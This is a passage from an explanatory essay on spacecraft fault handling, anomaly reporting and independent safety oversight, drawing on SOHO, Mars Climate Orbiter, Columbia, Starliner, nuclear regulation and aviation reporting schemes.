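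The only evidence that Gyro B was faulty was that it disagreed with Gyro A. Gyro B had caused a false alarm three hours earlier, which may have made operators readier to blame it. But the thruster firings and the Sun sensor readings didn't fit Gyro A's steady reading of zero. SOHO had also stored the last three sets of telemetry from before each emergency, which would have shown that Gyro A was stopped. The written instructions required operators to check both the stored telemetry and Gyro A before starting a recovery, but they checked neither. The control room they were using couldn't display the stored data conveniently, a problem somebody had reported in 1994.

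Standard procedure also required a review board of senior managers and engineers before anyone declared that a key component had failed, but nobody convened one. Such a board separates diagnosis from approval, as Childers recommends. Its job here would have been to ask what else supported the claim that Gyro B had failed. ECSS's protection against accidental commands would not have been enough, because the operators meant to switch the gyro off.

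The team had time to ask, since SOHO's designers intended its emergency mode to give the ground at least 48 hours, but they began the first recovery about two hours after the first alarm. In March, they had taken a similar shortcut and triggered a second emergency without lasting damage. NASA/ESA concluded that this had given them false confidence. Waiting alone might not have saved SOHO, because the stopped gyro made the emergency mode unstable. But checking whether Gyro A was spinning would have prevented the loss at any point in those five hours.

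The board found no onboard anomalies and blamed ground errors. That is a fair account of what failed that night, but the design made those errors more dangerous because the emergency mode relied on a software setting that operators had to remember to restore. The 2025 ECSS standard requires safe mode to reach a stable, safe condition from any starting condition, which SOHO's could not do. Onboard software can also act on a false reading on its own, as it did in 2016 when Japan's Hitomi observatory spun until it broke apart.

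SOHO was luckier and began sending brief signals again in early August, as Hellemans reported in *The Independent*. By the end of that month, ESA had reported good progress towards normal operation.

### When the people on board have to decide

On a crewed mission to Mars, astronauts could make decisions as well as the software and the ground. In *Extreme Problem Solving*, NASA researchers McTigue, Parisi and colleagues argue that about four astronauts would have to handle urgent problems that now go to more than 80 experts. Those experts, who support the space station from the ground, cover 22 disciplines and have over 600 years of combined console experience. They also have data that the astronauts often cannot see, and current training encourages crews to follow the ground's procedures exactly.

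Comparing 80 with four somewhat exaggerates the change in workload, because not every specialist works on every problem. But the crew can't know in advance which specialists it will need, so the loss of knowledge is real.

McTigue and colleagues counted 67 high-priority anomalies on the station from 2002 to 2019. Of these, 18 involved the station's own systems and needed urgent diagnosis, which is about one a year. At that rate, a Mars crew away for two or three years should expect two or three such anomalies, though a Mars ship would be a different machine and its rate could be higher or lower.

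In 1970, the crew of Apollo 13 survived an emergency on the way to the Moon with instructions from Houston. The researchers ask readers to imagine the same emergency with a 20-minute communication delay each way. A crew on the way to Mars would also have no resupply and could not get home quickly after stabilising the ship.

The time comparison still applies, but a problem can now go to the crew as well as to the software or the ground. Software would handle faults that do damage within seconds, and the ground could still lead on those that allow hours. The crew would take on the faults in between, which leave time for a person to think but not for an exchange with Earth. Gemini 8's astronauts were briefly in that position when their spacecraft began to spin while out of radio contact, but they had only one stuck thruster to deal with and were back on Earth the same day.

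McTigue and colleagues argue that to do this work, a crew would need the engineering data on board, training it can call up when a problem arises, and tools that help it form and test explanations. They reject "mission control in a box" because they judge that people solve unfamiliar problems better than existing technology can. Their paper dates from about 2021, before the current generation of AI models, so that comparison needs testing again. Whichever is better, the data needs to be on board, because neither an astronaut nor a program can diagnose a fault from measurements that only the ground receives.

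Giving the crew more authority would also weaken the separation between jobs. In a fast emergency, the same four people might have to run the ship, diagnose the fault, approve the remedy and check one another's work. They could still keep some of this separation by having an astronaut who did not propose the diagnosis look for evidence against it before anyone switches off a protection.

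## How an anomaly report is opened, graded and closed

Whether onboard software, the crew or ground controllers handle a fault, somebody has to work out what happened and whether it could happen again. Operators track that work in an anomaly report, a formal record that stays open until people have reviewed the anomaly's cause and remedy.

Suppose an Earth-observing satellite points itself with three reaction wheels and carries a fourth as a spare. One wheel stops for no apparent reason. Fault protection starts the spare within seconds, the satellite keeps taking pictures, and no customer notices. At the next pass, a controller finds a fault flag in the telemetry.

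### Opening the report

The stopped wheel is an anomaly even though service continues, because the satellite has lost its margin for another failure. Childers has a separate category for oddities that pose no immediate danger, such as a temperature that is higher than expected but still below its red limit. Suppose the wheel's motor had been drawing slightly more current each week for two months without setting off an alarm. The crew would log the drift, put it on a watch list and mention it at every shift change. A specialist would then decide whether the drift mattered.

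Recording such things takes time, and most of them probably come to nothing. But after the wheel stops, the log may be the quickest way to learn that the trouble began two months earlier. It also lets an engineer connect oddities that different shifts noticed, none of which looked important alone. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, reports problems in flight on a form called an Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report (ISA), a name that covers surprises as well as failures.

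Childers wants the record to include what happened, what the telemetry looked like, how long the event lasted, who was involved, what they decided, and what steps to take or avoid next time. The crew downloads the stored telemetry and copies the onboard computer's memory. Before sending further commands, the response team checks whether their order matters, since a careless command could erase the evidence.

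On the ground, engineers can be stricter. In *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards*, a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Leitner (2019) tells people who see a failure to stop work and change nothing, not even a cable or a software setting. They should record the state of the equipment and the room before anyone starts troubleshooting. Otherwise, they may never be able to reproduce the failure or prove it occurred. Operators of a tumbling satellite can't leave everything unchanged, but the invented satellite is flying safely on its spare wheel, so its operators can leave the stopped wheel alone. The engineers on Childers's Mission X restarted their failing wheel, and the contractor's quality system had no record of the failure.

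### Grading the stopped wheel

Childers's three classes set the urgency of the response.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The satellite is unsafe, or nobody can tell whether it is safe | Voltage below its critical limit and still falling |
| B | A possible threat to the mission or the satellite's lifespan | An unexpected switch to safe mode |
| C | No significant risk and little effect on the mission | A failed temperature sensor |

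The stopped wheel belongs in class B, because a unit may have failed but the satellite is safe. A controller can choose the class within minutes, since it depends on the satellite's condition, not on the cause of the problem. ESA's minor, medium and major categories for Integral similarly determine whom the controller must call.

JPL used a different scheme on missions including Voyager and Galileo, mainly for problems found before launch. In JPL's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports*, each report gets two numerical ratings, one for the effect the problem would have in flight, from negligible (1) to major (3), and one for confidence in the cause and the remedy. Certain combinations make the report a "Red Flag".

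| Effect in flight | 1: cause known, remedy certain | 2: cause unknown, remedy certain | 3: cause known, remedy doubtful | 4: cause unknown, remedy doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: negligible | | | | |
| 2: significant | | | Red Flag | Red Flag |
| 3: major | | | Red Flag | Red Flag |

Raters must ignore redundancy when they judge the effect. Without its spare wheel, the example satellite could not point properly, so the effect is rated 3. If the engineers never find out why the wheel stopped, and can only watch the motor current on the others, the second rating is 4 and the report carries a Red Flag. Weeks later, when the urgency has gone, managers can still see from the flag that the remaining wheels could stop in the same way.

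If a mistaken command turns the satellite away from the Sun and its battery starts to run down, that is a class A emergency. But if engineers then trace the command, change the ground software to block it and test the change, JPL's ratings would be 3 and 1, with no flag. An operator therefore needs the emergency class to decide how fast to react, and ratings like JPL's to decide how much to worry afterwards.

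JPL flagged fewer than 5 per cent of its reports. Each flagged report described the possible effect on the mission and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the project manager had to sign it. JPL also reviewed and rated any unrated report that had been open for 60 days.

Goddard also has red-flag reports, but Leitner uses the term for any reported failure that the team cannot verify or reproduce, or whose cause it cannot determine or correct. A failure with an unknown cause and a trusted remedy would therefore get a red flag at Goddard but not at JPL. JPL's rule makes sense before launch, when engineers can sometimes replace a whole suspect unit without knowing what went wrong inside it, but Goddard's rule is safer for a satellite in orbit.

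Some grading schemes serve people outside the operating team. Seradata's *Satellite Anomalies & Failures*, which draws on a database that also records insurance claims, puts total losses in class I and permanent losses of capability or lifespan in class II. These classes are useful for comparing failure rates, but a controller could not assign them while responding to an anomaly, before anybody knew whether the damage was permanent.

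### Finding the cause

The response team investigates the wheel. At Goddard, an anomaly review board does the investigating itself, unlike Childers's board of the same name. A project's manager, lead scientist or safety officer, among others, can convene it. The board's written charter should define the event without speculating about the cause, for example "the wheel stopped at 02:10" rather than "the bearing failed". Leitner puts expertise first when choosing members, but wants at least one person with no bias towards the design or a particular outcome.

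The board then keeps asking why until no useful question is left. In Leitner's example, a circuit board shut down during a test because its current exceeded 5 amperes. The current rose because a ceramic capacitor had lost its insulation. The capacitor lost its insulation because it had cracked and metal had bridged the crack. It cracked because the ceramic was weak and somebody had touched up the part by hand with a soldering iron. The root causes were the manufacturer's process and a poorly defined procedure for touching up parts. If the investigation had stopped at the capacitor, engineers would have replaced it and might have cracked the next one in the same way.

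Leitner also tells boards to look for evidence against their favourite explanation, because a correct explanation should fit all the data. SOHO's team did not do this before it switched off Gyro B.

An investigation after a serious loss can be very large. Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA orbiter, lost contact soon after its launch towards the Moon in February 2025. According to NASA's *LTB Anomaly Review Board DPMC Briefing* (2025), the board collected monthly reports, review documents, decision memos and a timeline of operations, then interviewed more than 50 people. Much of this paperwork was probably written before the loss, so investigators depend partly on records made when nothing seemed wrong.

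Members may still disagree at the end, and Childers's response team would record their objections. Leitner allows the chair to write the report without a consensus, because reaching one could take more time than it is worth, but says the chair should invite minority positions in writing and give them heavy consideration. If the chair and a dissenter still disagree when the report is complete, they discuss whether to include the minority report, often as an appendix. A member with a particularly strong objection can use NASA's formal process for dissenting opinions.

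This gives the chair a say in whether readers see an objection to the chair's own conclusion. Attaching every written dissent by default would be safer. It would add a few pages, but a later investigator might need the dissents if the accepted explanation turned out to be wrong.

### Closing the report

Under Childers's scheme, the response team can close a class C report once its members agree, but only the review board can close class A and B reports. The satellite may return to service long before the report is closed. The response team can disband before all actions are finished, and the review board then follows up on the rest.

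JPL's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval* describes a longer review process. System engineers review reports that involve the wider system, a design fault, an unknown cause or a Red Flag. The test and operations manager reviews reports from system tests and ground operations. Reliability engineers then review every report, compare its ratings with those of other reports and look for signs of the same fault elsewhere. Project managers receive each Red Flag report individually and a periodic summary of the rest.

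To close a report, JPL required an analysis of the problem and its effects on other equipment, and a remedy that fitted the analysis and had been put in place. The item also had to pass the test it had failed. Operators can't always meet that last condition in orbit, where repeating the test might endanger the spacecraft.

On one JPL mission, independent reviewers changed the risk rating of 25 per cent of the reports that contractors submitted. A quarter of those, or about 6 per cent of all the contractors' reports, concerned significant or Red Flag problems. JPL doesn't say how many ratings were raised or lowered, or whether the reviewers turned out to be right. But with that much disagreement, it would be unwise to let the people who built a system make the final decision on how serious its faults are.

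ESA tracks anomaly reports in its Anomaly Report Tracking System (ARTS), which also handles lessons learned and requests for configuration changes, according to ESA's *About ARTS*. Staff can assign a task to a named person or delegate it to another project. ARTS logs who made each update, and ESA keeps those names even after a person's account is closed.

Tracking software can't stop an organisation from closing a report for poor reasons. NASA had to revisit earlier investigations of Starliner, the Boeing capsule whose thrusters malfunctioned on its first crewed flight in 2024. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said those investigations had stopped short of the direct cause, treated the problem with a fix, or accepted it as unexplained. Leveson and Katz had criticised the practice of accepting problems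 as unexplained two decades earlier.

Sometimes a team can't find the cause, especially when the hardware is in orbit. Leitner advises the board to state plainly that it could not fulfil its charter, list the remaining explanations and say whether the project should record a continuing risk. In the case of the stopped wheel, the project would then know it was flying with an unexplained wheel problem.

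### Passing the lesson on

A fault in one wheel may also exist in every wheel from the same production line. Childers tells the response team to consider similar satellites during the investigation and to send their operators a preliminary alert if the fault could credibly recur, because a second wheel could fail before the final report is finished. With the customer's approval, the operator can also notify the manufacturer and its other customers. On Mission Y, the operators reported their receiver trouble to the customer but did not involve the companies that built the equipment.

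Some organisations also employ people to compare reports across missions. The Aerospace Corporation analyses all anomaly reports from US defence space missions for recurring problems, such as defective parts or inadequate tests, so that later programmes can check for them.

JPL's *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995) describes a file of short lessons that JPL kept for the same purpose. An incident qualified if it had seriously affected a mission or could have ended one, and if the lesson was likely to apply to other projects. JPL sent new entries to the relevant engineers and managers, and removed old ones that no longer applied. One entry concerned Mars Observer, a spacecraft lost in 1993. Its designers had reused equipment and software from Earth satellites without fully checking that they suited a three-year interplanetary mission. The lesson was that future projects should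 not rely on inherited designs without analyzing them thoroughly.

Filing a lesson does not ensure that the right people apply it. Five years later, JPL's navigators made a similar mistake when they assumed that another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, closely resembled its predecessor. As navigators rather than designers, they may never have thought of the Mars Observer entry as relevant to them.

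### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, when a units error caused it to fly too close to Mars. The navigators had seen signs of trouble five months before the loss.

The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow its reaction wheels, and each firing slightly changed its path. Software on the ground calculated these pushes for the navigators in pound-seconds instead of newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated every push by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected.

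For the first four months, formatting errors made the files unusable. The contractor emailed the navigators when a firing was taking place, and they estimated its effect themselves. They began using corrected files in April 1999, and within a week they could see that the figures were too low. The reason was hard to find because radio measurements showed only motion along the line to Earth, and the firings pushed the spacecraft mostly at right angles to that line.

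NASA (1999), the first report of the board that investigated the loss, found that the team had tried to resolve the conflicting data by email instead of filing an ISA. Some project members did not understand what an ISA was for. The operations project also had no mission assurance manager, whose job would have included tracking ISAs to resolution. An open ISA should stay on a list until somebody explains the problem, so it is harder to overlook than an email that can go unanswered.

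Nobody was required to explain this anomaly before the spacecraft reached Mars. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an extra manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's path, but had not completed the analysis, tests or procedures for it. An hour before arrival, the navigators calculated that the spacecraft would pass as low as 110 kilometres above Mars. It could have survived at 80 kilometres, but a later calculation put the true height at 57 kilometres.

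On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. Within two days, the team had found the units error. The search was easier once everyone knew that something had gone badly wrong, but the team could probably have found the error as early as April. The spacecraft's own computer had calculated the velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn about this data until long after launch.

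An ISA might not have saved the mission, because somebody could have closed it with a plausible but wrong explanation, as the space station team did when it blamed a drink bag for the water in Luca Parmitano's helmet. NASA's board treated the failure to use the reporting system as part of a contributing cause, not as the root cause. I still give that failure more weight than the units error, because engineers will always make some such errors and the reporting system exists to catch them.

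NASA's *Mission Assurance During Mars Climate Orbiter Operations (1999)* (2000) called for every flight project to use ISAs to report and track anomalies after launch, and for managers to enforce the rule rigidly. It also called for each project to have an independent mission assurance representative during operations.

### What a count of reports can show

A large collection of reports can reveal problems that a single report would not. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* covers 1,580 ISAs from 1977 to 1991, from the Voyager missions to the outer planets and the Magellan mission to Venus. JPL's analysts classed 38 per cent of the errors as human. Their preliminary search for groups of related errors used only 204 Magellan reports, and they had not yet scored the Voyager ones.

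A share of 38 per cent is a good reason to spend money on training and on checking commands, but it does not measure how often operators make mistakes. If it applies to all 1,580 reports, it represents about 600 errors, which would be one in every hundred commands if operators had sent 60,000, or one in ten thousand if they had sent six million. The count also leaves out anything people failed to report, such as the Mars Climate Orbiter navigators' concerns. For the same reason, a rise in reports may mean that a mission is going worse, or only that its staff have become more willing to report problems.

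The label "human error" can also hide a design problem, as it could with SOHO's stopped gyro. In *Review of Significant Incidents and Close Calls in Human Spaceflight*, Silva-Martinez, Ellenberger and Dory (2017) re-examined NASA's incidents for design decisions that had made human errors likely. Many of these decisions would go unrecorded if each report had only one label.

Sorting each report under several headings helps reveal patterns. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski did this for nearly 200 anomalies on seven spacecraft and found several patterns they had not expected.

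The US National Academies say that the cause of the vast majority of satellite anomalies is recorded as "unknown", because few spacecraft carry instruments that could identify it. Human errors may be overrepresented among the anomalies that investigators do explain, since a mistaken command usually leaves a trace in the ground control log, while a tiny particle that hits a satellite may leave none.

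### Too many reports

The Voyager and Magellan reports averaged about two a week over fifteen years. *Toward Baselining Software Anomalies in NASA Missions* (Layman, Zelkowitz and colleagues, 2012) drew on 14,500 anomalies from across NASA's uncrewed missions. The engineers who investigate such reports often also run a spacecraft. If the list of open reports grows too long, they may close some just to shorten it, or stop reporting small surprises.

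After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, NASA's investigation board wanted the orbiter's sister project, Mars Polar Lander, to encourage staff to write up any issue as an ISA. An organisation can sustain that policy only if most reports need little further work. Childers's rule for class C keeps minor problems away from senior managers, as does JPL's practice of marking only a small share of reports as Red Flags. Leitner warns that the full board procedure is too burdensome for a typical anomaly. Somebody may give a serious problem too low a grade, so somebody else should at least spot-check the reports that never reach a board.

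ESA and Germany's space operations centre have been trying to automate some of this work. *Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for handling incidents at ground stations. Engineers learn of these incidents from logs emailed daily, and a critical one may have to wait until the right person is on shift. Records of past investigations are scattered across ARTS, emails, documents and chats. When an engineer changes an incident's category, the reason isn't officially recorded. The number of missions is growing much faster than the number of ground stations, and Policella and colleagues expect manual handling to become unsustainable soon.

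One tool searches old records for similar incidents and suggests a category for the new one. It can do this by majority vote, so if three of the five most similar incidents involved a receiver, for example, the new one also goes under "receiver". In the other method, a language model compares the possible categories with the incident and its precedents. The tool also answers engineers' questions, and a second model checks whether the retrieved documents support those answers.

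In May 2025, the developers were still trying to stop the assistant from making things up, and they gave no figures for its accuracy. It used a small version of Llama 3, a 2024 model. Much stronger models are now available, but they would not solve every problem. If engineers had wrongly blamed the receiver in those three earlier cases, a majority vote would repeat their mistake and make it look better supported. A new kind of fault would have no true precedent, so the vote would misclassify it as an old one. The engineers who tried the tool insisted on seeing the similar incidents for themselves, which at least gives them a chance to notice when the comparison doesn't fit.

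## Safety checks and reporting channels outside the chain of command

Suppose a project manager has promised to launch a satellite on Friday, and on Wednesday a quality engineer finds a test result she can't explain. If she answers to that manager, she has to ask for a delay from the person with the most to lose by granting it, who also sets her budget and may decide her next job. Even if she is honest about the result, she can fail to get the delay, because the manager can allow her one day for an analysis that needs five, then point out on Thursday night that she hasn't proved anything is wrong.

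NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and couldn't carry out detailed analyses themselves. They could either endorse the programme's engineering or argue against it in meetings where the programme nearly always had more data and analysts.

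### Money, judgement and the power to stop

A checker can be independent in budget, technical judgement or authority to stop work. If the budget is independent, somebody outside the project pays for the check, so the project can't cut it back when time or money runs short. Checkers with independent technical judgement have their own experts and enough data to reach a conclusion without relying on the project's analysis. If a checker has authority to stop work, a launch, test or repair can't go ahead until the checker agrees or is overruled by somebody more senior.

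Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A factory inspector may have the power to hold back a part but rely entirely on the manufacturer's drawings to judge it. A review panel paid by headquarters may understand a problem better than the project team does but have power only to write a report. A separate box on an organisation chart, like the one for product assurance on Integral, doesn't show which of these a checker has. The same questions apply to the outside evaluators whom AI companies invite in.

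The three also depend on one another. An inspector who has a veto but no analysts will seldom have a strong enough reason to use it, and even a good analyst can be ignored without a veto.

### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

Eighty-two seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to a NASA case study (2013), this was the seventh time foam had come off that part of the tank, but nobody had seen such a large strike so late in the ascent. None of the 12 ground camera sites had a clear view of the impact.

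Bob Page, who chaired the group of engineers analysing launch images, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to explore whether the US military could photograph the wing in orbit. A contractor's manager made a second request on 21 January, and the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers working out what the foam had done, made a third the same day. The team sent its request through its own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took it as something the department wanted rather than something the flight needed.

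On 22 January, Hale called a military representative, who began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the effort stopped that morning. She had asked other managers and found none with a requirement for the images, but she had not asked the Debris Assessment Team.

Ham later told reporters that she never received a formal request for the pictures and that the subject did not come up at the management team's meetings (Spaceflight Now, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, 2003). Her statement is compatible with the board's account, because several people wanted the pictures but none of them had asked in a way that obliged a manager to answer. The New York Times (2003) reported that a senior official at headquarters also turned down an offer of help from a surveillance agency. Furniss reported testimony in which the board's chairman,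 Hal Gehman, blamed NASA's bureaucracy for the missed offer.

The shuttle programme manager, Ronald Dittemore, gave two other reasons, according to Spaceflight Now. Past experience suggested that the pictures would not be sharp enough to show damage to individual tiles, and an analysis led by Boeing had concluded that Columbia could land safely. The first was a technical judgement that somebody could have tested. The second was circular, because the engineers doing the analysis had asked for the pictures to find out how bad the damage was.

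The board thought the engineers had been made to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. Without images, the engineers could not prove it safe or unsafe. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the debris team, wrote an email calling the refusal to request images wrong and close to irresponsible, but he did not send it because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. A safety manager at headquarters discussed the images with safety staff in Houston and with NASA's head of safety. They were all outside the shuttle programme's chain of command, but they deferred to it and took the matter no further.

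Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February. Nobody knows whether pictures would have saved the crew. A study NASA did for the board concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, which was already being prepared for its next flight, might have been possible but would have been very difficult.

### The technical authority, and its revision

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident's organisational causes to the shuttle programme's history and culture, including years of tight resources and schedule pressure. It recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. Board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

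The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Three months before Columbia's last flight, foam from the same area struck a booster on another shuttle. Managers assigned someone to look into it but did not class it as an in-flight anomaly. If the people who want to fly can also decide what counts as an anomaly, they can keep problems out of the system described in the previous section.

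NASA set up an engineering and safety centre in 2003 to run its own tests and analyses for any project. By early 2005 it had also created an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named engineers called technical warrant holders. According to Coppinger, several members of the group that reviewed NASA's preparations for flying again were disappointed with its work overall, but their co-leader, Thomas Stafford, said the new authority could continue the monitoring.

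In 2006 and 2007, NASA replaced the warrant holders with three lines of technical authority, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. Each line runs from headquarters through NASA's field centres to people who work alongside a project but are not funded by it. The project manager formally accepts any remaining risk to people, but the technical authorities must first agree that it is acceptable, and the people exposed to it must consent. If the manager and the authorities disagree, the dispute goes up both chains, to the head of NASA if necessary.

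This gives projects easier access to their checkers than the original scheme did. It also exposes the checkers more to the pressures they are supposed to resist, because they meet every week with the people responsible for the schedule.

### Starliner and the question of who was deciding

The new arrangement had a hard test in the summer of 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule was carrying two astronauts to the space station when five of its thrusters failed, and it could no longer move forward to dock. Engineers recovered four of the thrusters and Starliner docked, but NASA spent most of the summer deciding whether the astronauts could safely return in it. Starliner returned empty in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

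The first outside verdict, from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, was favourable. Congress created the panel after the fatal Apollo 1 fire, and its members had watched some of the decisions being made. They wrote in the panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof of safety instead of making dissenters prove danger. They were less satisfied with how roles were defined. Boeing had run one meeting to assess the data, a NASA board had then asked for more analysis, and the relationship between the two was unclear. The panel also couldn't tell how a backup requirement for the crew module's thrusters had been waived without the data to justify it.

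By December 2025, the panel was more critical. It found that for far too long nobody was clear who owned the risk or who had authority to decide (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). Panel member Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander, said that NASA's commercial crew programme and Boeing were signalling that the astronauts would return on Starliner, while other parts of NASA disagreed. He would have preferred to rule Starliner out unless engineers could ensure the failures would not recur during the return.

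That choice of default matters a great deal when the evidence is inconclusive, as it still was in August. If the plan is to use the capsule unless somebody finds a reason not to, it will probably be used even if its safety is still in doubt.

NASA's own investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and NASA published their report in February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, the opposite of what the panel had praised a year earlier. Others described shouting in meetings, and one compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". There was no published agenda, so people went to every meeting in case managers decided about the crew's return there. According to Astronomy, colleagues berated some safety engineers while their microphones were muted.

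The panel and the investigators may have seen different things. The panel observed senior reviews and talked to NASA's leaders, while the investigators spoke to people much lower in the organization. I would give more weight to the investigators' interviews when judging how it felt to disagree, since that is hard to see in a formal review.

The investigators named three root causes, none of them a broken part:

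- NASA took a "hands-off approach" early in the programme and never gained enough data and knowledge about the capsule to accept it.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate during design, so the thrusters operated outside the range for which Boeing had qualified them.
- The programme wanted two working suppliers of crew transport, and this led it to accept more risk.

The first of these is a loss of technical independence. NASA had the authority to refuse the capsule but had not kept the knowledge it needed to judge it. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* describes a similar warning in the panel's 2025 report that buying spaceflight as a service blurs responsibility for safety while NASA loses technical oversight. Schedule pressure was also almost constant, as the programme was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months of the five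 years before the flight.

During Starliner's 2024 flight, NASA could have moved the investigation from the programme to the safety office by declaring a mishap or a "high visibility close call". It had made such declarations after Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019 and after water filled Luca Parmitano's helmet in 2013. It made none in 2024, although the costs were more than a hundred times the $2 million threshold for a type A mishap, the most serious class. Isaacman, NASA's administrator, attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation. A new administrator can easily blame the previous leadership, but the investigators finished their report in November 2025, the month before he took office.

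The final decision still looks right, because one of the crew module's thrusters failed during the empty return, and the investigators concluded that losing one more on the same axis would have killed a crew. The people who disagreed with the programme prevailed, but only after a summer in which many staff didn't know what question they were supposed to be answering. NASA has classed the flight as a type A mishap, and its advisory panel wants unambiguous criteria for such declarations. In June 2026, the next flight, with no crew, was possibly still a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

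### Nuclear plants and the telephone deadline

US nuclear regulations allow less of that kind of discretion. Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50) sets out how companies must run quality assurance for reactors. Quality assurance staff must have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them sufficient independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. Inspectors may not inspect their own work, and auditors may not be directly responsible for the areas they audit.

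Appendix B does not specify where these staff must appear on the organisation chart, and the company that owns the reactor still pays them. It also does not explicitly give them the power to stop work, although companies commonly do so in their own quality programmes. The rule mainly concerns their judgement and access to senior managers, and an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has to notice if the company ignores them.

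The NRC therefore needs to hear about trouble quickly. Two other sections of 10 CFR 50, numbered 50.72 and 50.73, set the deadlines.

| Deadline | Examples of what the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | It has declared an emergency |
| 4 hours | A running reactor's protection system has shut it down unexpectedly |
| 8 hours | A condition could have prevented a safety system from doing its job |
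| 60 days | A written report on the event, with its causes and the corrective actions |

The early reports are telephone calls, and the plant doesn't need to know the cause before making one. If later analysis shows that the event did not meet the criteria, the plant can retract the report. Making the call is cheap, and nobody has to decide that the event was embarrassing enough to count. (In May 2025, a presidential order told the NRC to revise its rules wholesale, so the details may change.)

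Outside regulators can also demand proof of danger before they act, as NASA's managers did with Columbia. In 2001, NRC staff suspected that parts of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio might be cracked and wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. They then agreed to let it run until mid-February. After it shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a large cavity through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money, and that it had in effect required absolute proof of a problem before it would order a shutdown. The NRC had its own experts and the legal power to close the plant, but no rule that uncertainty alone was enough reason to act.

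### Getting pilots to report themselves

A nuclear plant's instruments record an automatic shutdown whether or not anyone reports it. But in aviation, the two people who made a mistake may be its only witnesses, and they have good reason not to report it.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to go. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

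The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the job in 1976. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots. Unlike in the case of NASA's own safety staff, the source of the money matters less here than who sees the names.

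A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts can call the reporter for more detail. They then return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing. They remove identifying details before publishing reports in a database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, the analysts alert the FAA without naming the source.

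The date stamp is valuable because the FAA may learn of the mistake in some other way, for example from radar. It can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
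- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The programme doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. The protection limits what the FAA does but doesn't bind employers.

The ten-day limit gives people a reason to report before they know whether anyone noticed. It also affects what they report, because pilots can help protect their licence by reporting that they flew at the wrong altitude but gain nothing personally by reporting a confusing procedure.

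### Duties and just culture in Europe

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, relies more on mandatory reporting. Pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report listed kinds of occurrence, and they can report anything else through a voluntary channel. An individual has 72 hours after becoming aware of an occurrence to report it, normally to their employer. The organisation then has 72 hours after learning of it to tell the national authority. If the organisation identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the individual's report and, in principle, its final results within three months.

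An obligation to report would not work well if people expected to be punished for reporting, so the regulation requires a just culture. In a just culture, people are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. An employer may not use a report against the person who made it or against others it mentions. A state may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it learned of only through a report, although national criminal law can override this.

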